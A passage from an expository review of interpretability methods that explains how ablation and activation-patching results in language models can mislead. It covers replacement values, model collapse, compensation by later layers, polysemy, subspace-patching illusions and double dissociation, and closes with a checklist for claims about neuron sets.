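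For the other failures, they looked at an earlier step. The word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top candidate at layer 16 for 43.3% of English prompts, compared with 32.7% in the other languages. Adding five solved examples to the prompt narrowed this gap, so they derived a second vector from such examples. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by 37.6 points in the lowest-scoring language.

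The translation vector is an average over many facts and all the languages, so it can't supply the answer to a particular question. The model must already have had many of the correct answers available when it processed the questions in Japanese or Korean, even though it gave wrong ones.

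## What can make an ablation or patching result misleading

An intervention usually changes more than the researcher intended. If a researcher zeroes a model's French-selective neurons and the model gets worse at French, those neurons may have carried something that French requires. But the zeros may instead have disrupted the later layers, or the neurons may matter for every kind of text. If the model doesn't get worse, other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss. These problems apply equally to experiments on languages, grammar and facts, although researchers have measured most of them on English tasks.

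### The replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a prediction. *Deletion* removes information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* introduces false information. The new value may make later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows what the component contributed.

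Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a French sentence and 2 on its English translation. Setting it to 2 on the French sentence replaces the French value with the English one. Setting it to 0 moves it twice as far, to a value that neither sentence produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If $a$ is the activation on the prompt and $a'$ the activation on a contrasting prompt, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

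$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it is, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. In the example, $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −3. For a pair with activations of 4 and 3.8, the dose is −39. Zeroing this neuron on a thousand sentences therefore means running a thousand interventions of different strengths. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can also be far from 0 for pairs with a small contrast.

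Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least harm. If $M(x; a)$ is the model's output on text $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference from the intact model's output $M(x)$, they choose

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big).$$

A constant can't carry information that varies between texts, so this replacement deletes as much information as zero or the mean does. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random value is a mixture of constants. Any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

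They tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". Counterfactual replacement takes the activation from the same prompt with other names. The middle column is for the median component:

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
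|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

Spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this task. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual replacement, so a researcher who relied on it could pick out the wrong ones.

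Like the average in mean ablation, the best constant depends on the reference texts, so for language-selective neurons the search should cover several languages.

The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero and mean ablation on six tasks in five models. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for sets of neurons, depending on the selection method. But the two methods can still differ on a particular set. For the Spanish neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, mean patching did eleven times as much damage as zeroing. The simplest way to find out whether a result depends on the replacement is to run zero, mean and counterfactual replacement on the same neurons.

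### Damage to the whole model

Switching off a few neurons can stop a model from working at all. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. They ranked the feed-forward neurons of its language model by activation strength and switched them off in order, starting with the strongest. Switching off five of about 352,000 raised the perplexity on pictures of dogs from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model no longer produced meaningful text. The paper's headline count of four neurons refers to coordinates of the feed-forward output.

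Removing the same five neurons broke the model on all ten kinds of object tested and on text without an image, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only pictures of dogs would have found that these five neurons are necessary for describing dogs and that random sets are not, but would have missed that the model needs the same five for everything else tested. A random set of five would include one of the critical neurons only about once in 14,000 draws, so a control matched only by number is weak evidence here. A better control would draw from neurons that are about as active as the selected ones. Armstrong and colleagues instead avoided the problem by setting aside the most active 0.1% of neurons before they removed any.

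Models also differ in how many neurons they can lose before they collapse. InstructBLIP, another vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, collapsed only after losing 1,200 to 10,600 neurons, depending on the kind of object.

The same difficulty affects Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, who removed individual weights instead of neurons. They trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese or French, and scored each weight $\theta$ for each language $\ell$ by its size times the total size of its gradients during this training:

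$$I_\ell(\theta) = |\theta| \sum_t \left| \frac{\partial L_\ell}{\partial \theta^{(t)}} \right| .$$

The 1% of weights with the highest sum over the three languages formed the "core". The language-specific weights were those that ranked much higher for one language than for either of the others. Cui and colleagues set one group at a time to zero, then used the model's internal vectors to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60%.

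The intervention also raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model has a vocabulary of roughly 152,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity of 152,000, about 25 times lower than the damaged model's. Almost anything computed from the damaged model's vectors should therefore get worse too. Cui and colleagues compared the core with random weights, but they acknowledge that this control doesn't fully exclude a general loss of ability.

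They propose two further controls, which they did not run. A *dose-response* test would remove different percentages of the core and track how brain prediction falls. A *matched-performance* control would compare groups of weights whose removal does equal harm to the model's general ability. For example, if removing 0.01% of the core and removing 5% of random weights each doubled the perplexity, but brain prediction fell further without the core weights, general damage could not explain the difference.

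The language-specific results are less vulnerable to this problem because the three groups are the same size and serve as controls for one another. In Mistral-8B, removing the weights for a language reduced the prediction of brain activity most for its native speakers. These effects were smaller than those of removing the core, and removing English or French weights affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

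Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) controlled for the severity of damage in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in five models with about a billion parameters. Another language model then checked the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after damage to a feed-forward matrix and in 56.8% after damage to an attention matrix. Feed-forward damage produced more vague and off-topic text, while attention damage affected fluency and word forms more. This contrast remained when the researchers compared lesions with similar total numbers of symptoms, so it doesn't just reflect more severe damage to one part. However, the contrast is small and concerns whole matrices rather than individual neurons.

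### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also understate what a component does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the token that the intact model preferred.

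In some cases, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing an attention layer that normally adds 3 points to a token's score would lower the score by only about 0.9. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, causes this compensation, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

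The word "compensation" suggests a backup that switches on after a loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposing components were active all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to various doses and measured how much each of 81 directions elsewhere in the network, many of them single neurons, contributed to the right answer. For most directions $r$, the contribution followed a straight line:

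$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the direction contributes −1.5, which works against the right answer. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.5. Someone who compared only these two points would see the direction as compensating for the lost signal, when in fact the core neurons' signal had been making it oppose the right answer. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

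A backup with a threshold would instead give a flat line with a bend. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at three doses and predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is decent evidence against an abrupt switch, but many smooth curves would pass the same test. They also studied only one task, and chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

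On either account, a weak effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, just as an incomplete removal guided by a probe doesn't show that a model ignores a property. The same limit applies to damage matrices, where the claim that Spanish neurons are specific to Spanish relies on null results, the near-zero cells for other languages. The model could normally use some of the same neurons for French but have better substitutes for them.

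To check for this, researchers can measure a component's direct contribution to the output as well as the total effect of removing it. They can also remove the component and its suspected substitutes together, as Deng and colleagues did with pairs of French features and Chen and colleagues with pairs of knowledge neurons. Results from small models may understate how often this is necessary. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, unlike at a billion parameters, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once.

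### Neurons with several roles and signals without a neuron

Ablations are hard to interpret when a neuron has several unrelated roles, but some neurons only appear to have them. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a neuron active for both "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside may just respond to the word itself.

They compared neuron activity on pairs of sentences, using 407 English words with several meanings and nine models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The pairs shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. If $S$ is the average similarity of activity for each kind of pair, their measure of the influence of word form is

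$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, other meaning}} - S_{\text{other word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{both same}} - S_{\text{both different}}} .$$

A positive $R$ means that sharing a word makes the activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, which gives an $R$ of 0.45. $R$ was positive in every model.

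Much of this similarity could come from the model's input token vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it is not just inherited from those vectors, but by their own criterion, $R$ would then have to be higher in the feed-forward layers than in the vectors. $R$ is between 0.71 and 0.88 for the token vectors, while it falls from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2.

Results on shared neurons are ambiguous in the same way when two languages spell a word alike. A neuron that is active for both English "bank" and German *Bank* may respond to the spelling rather than the meaning, just as multilingual BERT's shared neurons for facts about Google may respond to the name. Comparing such pairs with translations that look different, such as "dog" and *Hund*, would help distinguish the two.

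The opposite problem is a signal spread across many neurons. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is more active on French than on Spanish by 0.1 standard deviations, and they otherwise vary independently. Each neuron alone is nearly useless for telling the languages apart, but the sum of their activations differs by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2 standard deviations. Removing any ten of these neurons leaves 99.5% of that separation, so ablating the "top" ten would have almost no effect even if the model relies on the sum.

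Removing directions instead of neurons can reach such signals. Ait Hou and Hwa found 20 directions, at most 1% of the activation space's dimensions, whose removal shrank the gap between the two kinds of pairs by 37% to 51%. Removing 50 reversed the gap, which shows how easily a removal can go too far. Sparse-autoencoder features are another alternative, but they don't necessarily avoid the ambiguity. Between 18% and 36% of the active features in the autoencoders tested responded to a word regardless of its meaning.

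### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Patching along a direction can also mislead when the direction combines a component that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with one that would affect the output but stays constant on ordinary text. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary text, but increasing it would make later layers produce a plural verb.

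A researcher now patches only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a plural prompt, (1, 0), into a singular prompt, (−1, 0). The prompts differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along $v$ is (1, 1). The patched vector is therefore (0, 1), and the model writes a plural verb. The researcher would conclude that the model stores number along $v$, although the model does not normally use this direction to choose a verb.

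In 2023, Makelov and colleagues called this problem an illusion of subspace patching. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under that definition, and they attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the point as contested.

A direction can be right even if later layers ignore part of it. If both coordinates were 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, the same patch would work because the second coordinate, which later layers read, would encode number. Two checks distinguish these toy cases. Copying the whole vector has no effect in the first case, because it leaves the second coordinate at 0, but produces the plural verb in the second case. Patching only the second coordinate gives the same pair of results.

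Dumas and colleagues avoid this problem by copying whole vectors. Swapping a single neuron also avoids it, because the neuron takes a value it has on the other prompt. The problem can arise with probe directions, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, which combine many coordinates.

### Double dissociation

An intervention may have a large effect on one language and a small effect on another only because the first is easier to damage. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to part A impairs only ability A and damage to part B impairs only ability B. In a damage matrix, a double dissociation appears as large values only on the diagonal, with the same measure used for every language.

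*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why a random control can't replace a comparison with components selected for another task. The study covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the attention heads and feed-forward blocks selected for the task did more harm than removing random sets matched in number and type. But on average, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. For sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With a second selection method, the differences were 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

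Neurons were therefore much more specific to a task than whole blocks were, but also much less consistent from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the number selected for an average example. A set of neurons can thus be specific to a task and still miss most of the neurons that matter for a given question.

Ait Hou and Hwa report a double dissociation for two meanings of a word. They replaced the activations of equal numbers of GPT-2 neurons with their averages, for 53 words, and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning:

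| Neurons replaced | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active for both meanings | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for meaning B is convincing, but the result for meaning A is weaker because replacing random neurons changed perplexity by 0.64, more than the supposed effect, though in the opposite direction. The paper's summary says selective neurons are 6.6 times as specific as those active for both meanings, but this figure averages the two results, so readers can't see the difference between them.

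Even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has two separate parts. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Plaut and Shallice produced double dissociations by applying graded damage to a small network without separate modules.

### A checklist for claims about neuron sets

A claim that a model stores something in a particular set of neurons should pass five tests:

1. *Held-out data.* Researchers should choose the neurons on one set of texts and measure the damage on another. Suppose 10,000 neurons have no effect at all, and each measured effect is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 neurons with the largest measured effects would average about 2.7, but their average on new texts would be near zero. A second corpus also guards against neurons that respond to the topics or style of the first.
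2. *Matched controls.* The control neurons should match the selected ones in number, layer and typical activity, and ideally there should also be a control that does equal damage overall. A single random set isn't enough, as the spread between the three in *CRANE* illustrates.
3. *Double dissociation.* Removing set A should harm only A, and removing set B should harm only B. The tests should include abilities that both sets might plausibly serve, such as mathematics for neurons selected on program code.
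4. *Sufficiency.* Activating or patching the set should produce the behaviour. The strict version replaces everything outside the set, which makes the choice of replacement value even more important. Li and Janson found much less damage in such tests with their best constants than with counterfactual activations, so a set may fail only because of what replaced the rest of the network. A successful edit is no substitute for this test, because an edit can work in a layer that isn't where the model stores the fact.
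5. *Stability across selection methods.* A different reasonable method should find many of the same neurons, or at least a set with the same effects. The two methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* produced neuron sets with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.16 for the same task, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. Effects can differ as well: of the three methods compared in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, only one found English neurons whose patching harmed English.
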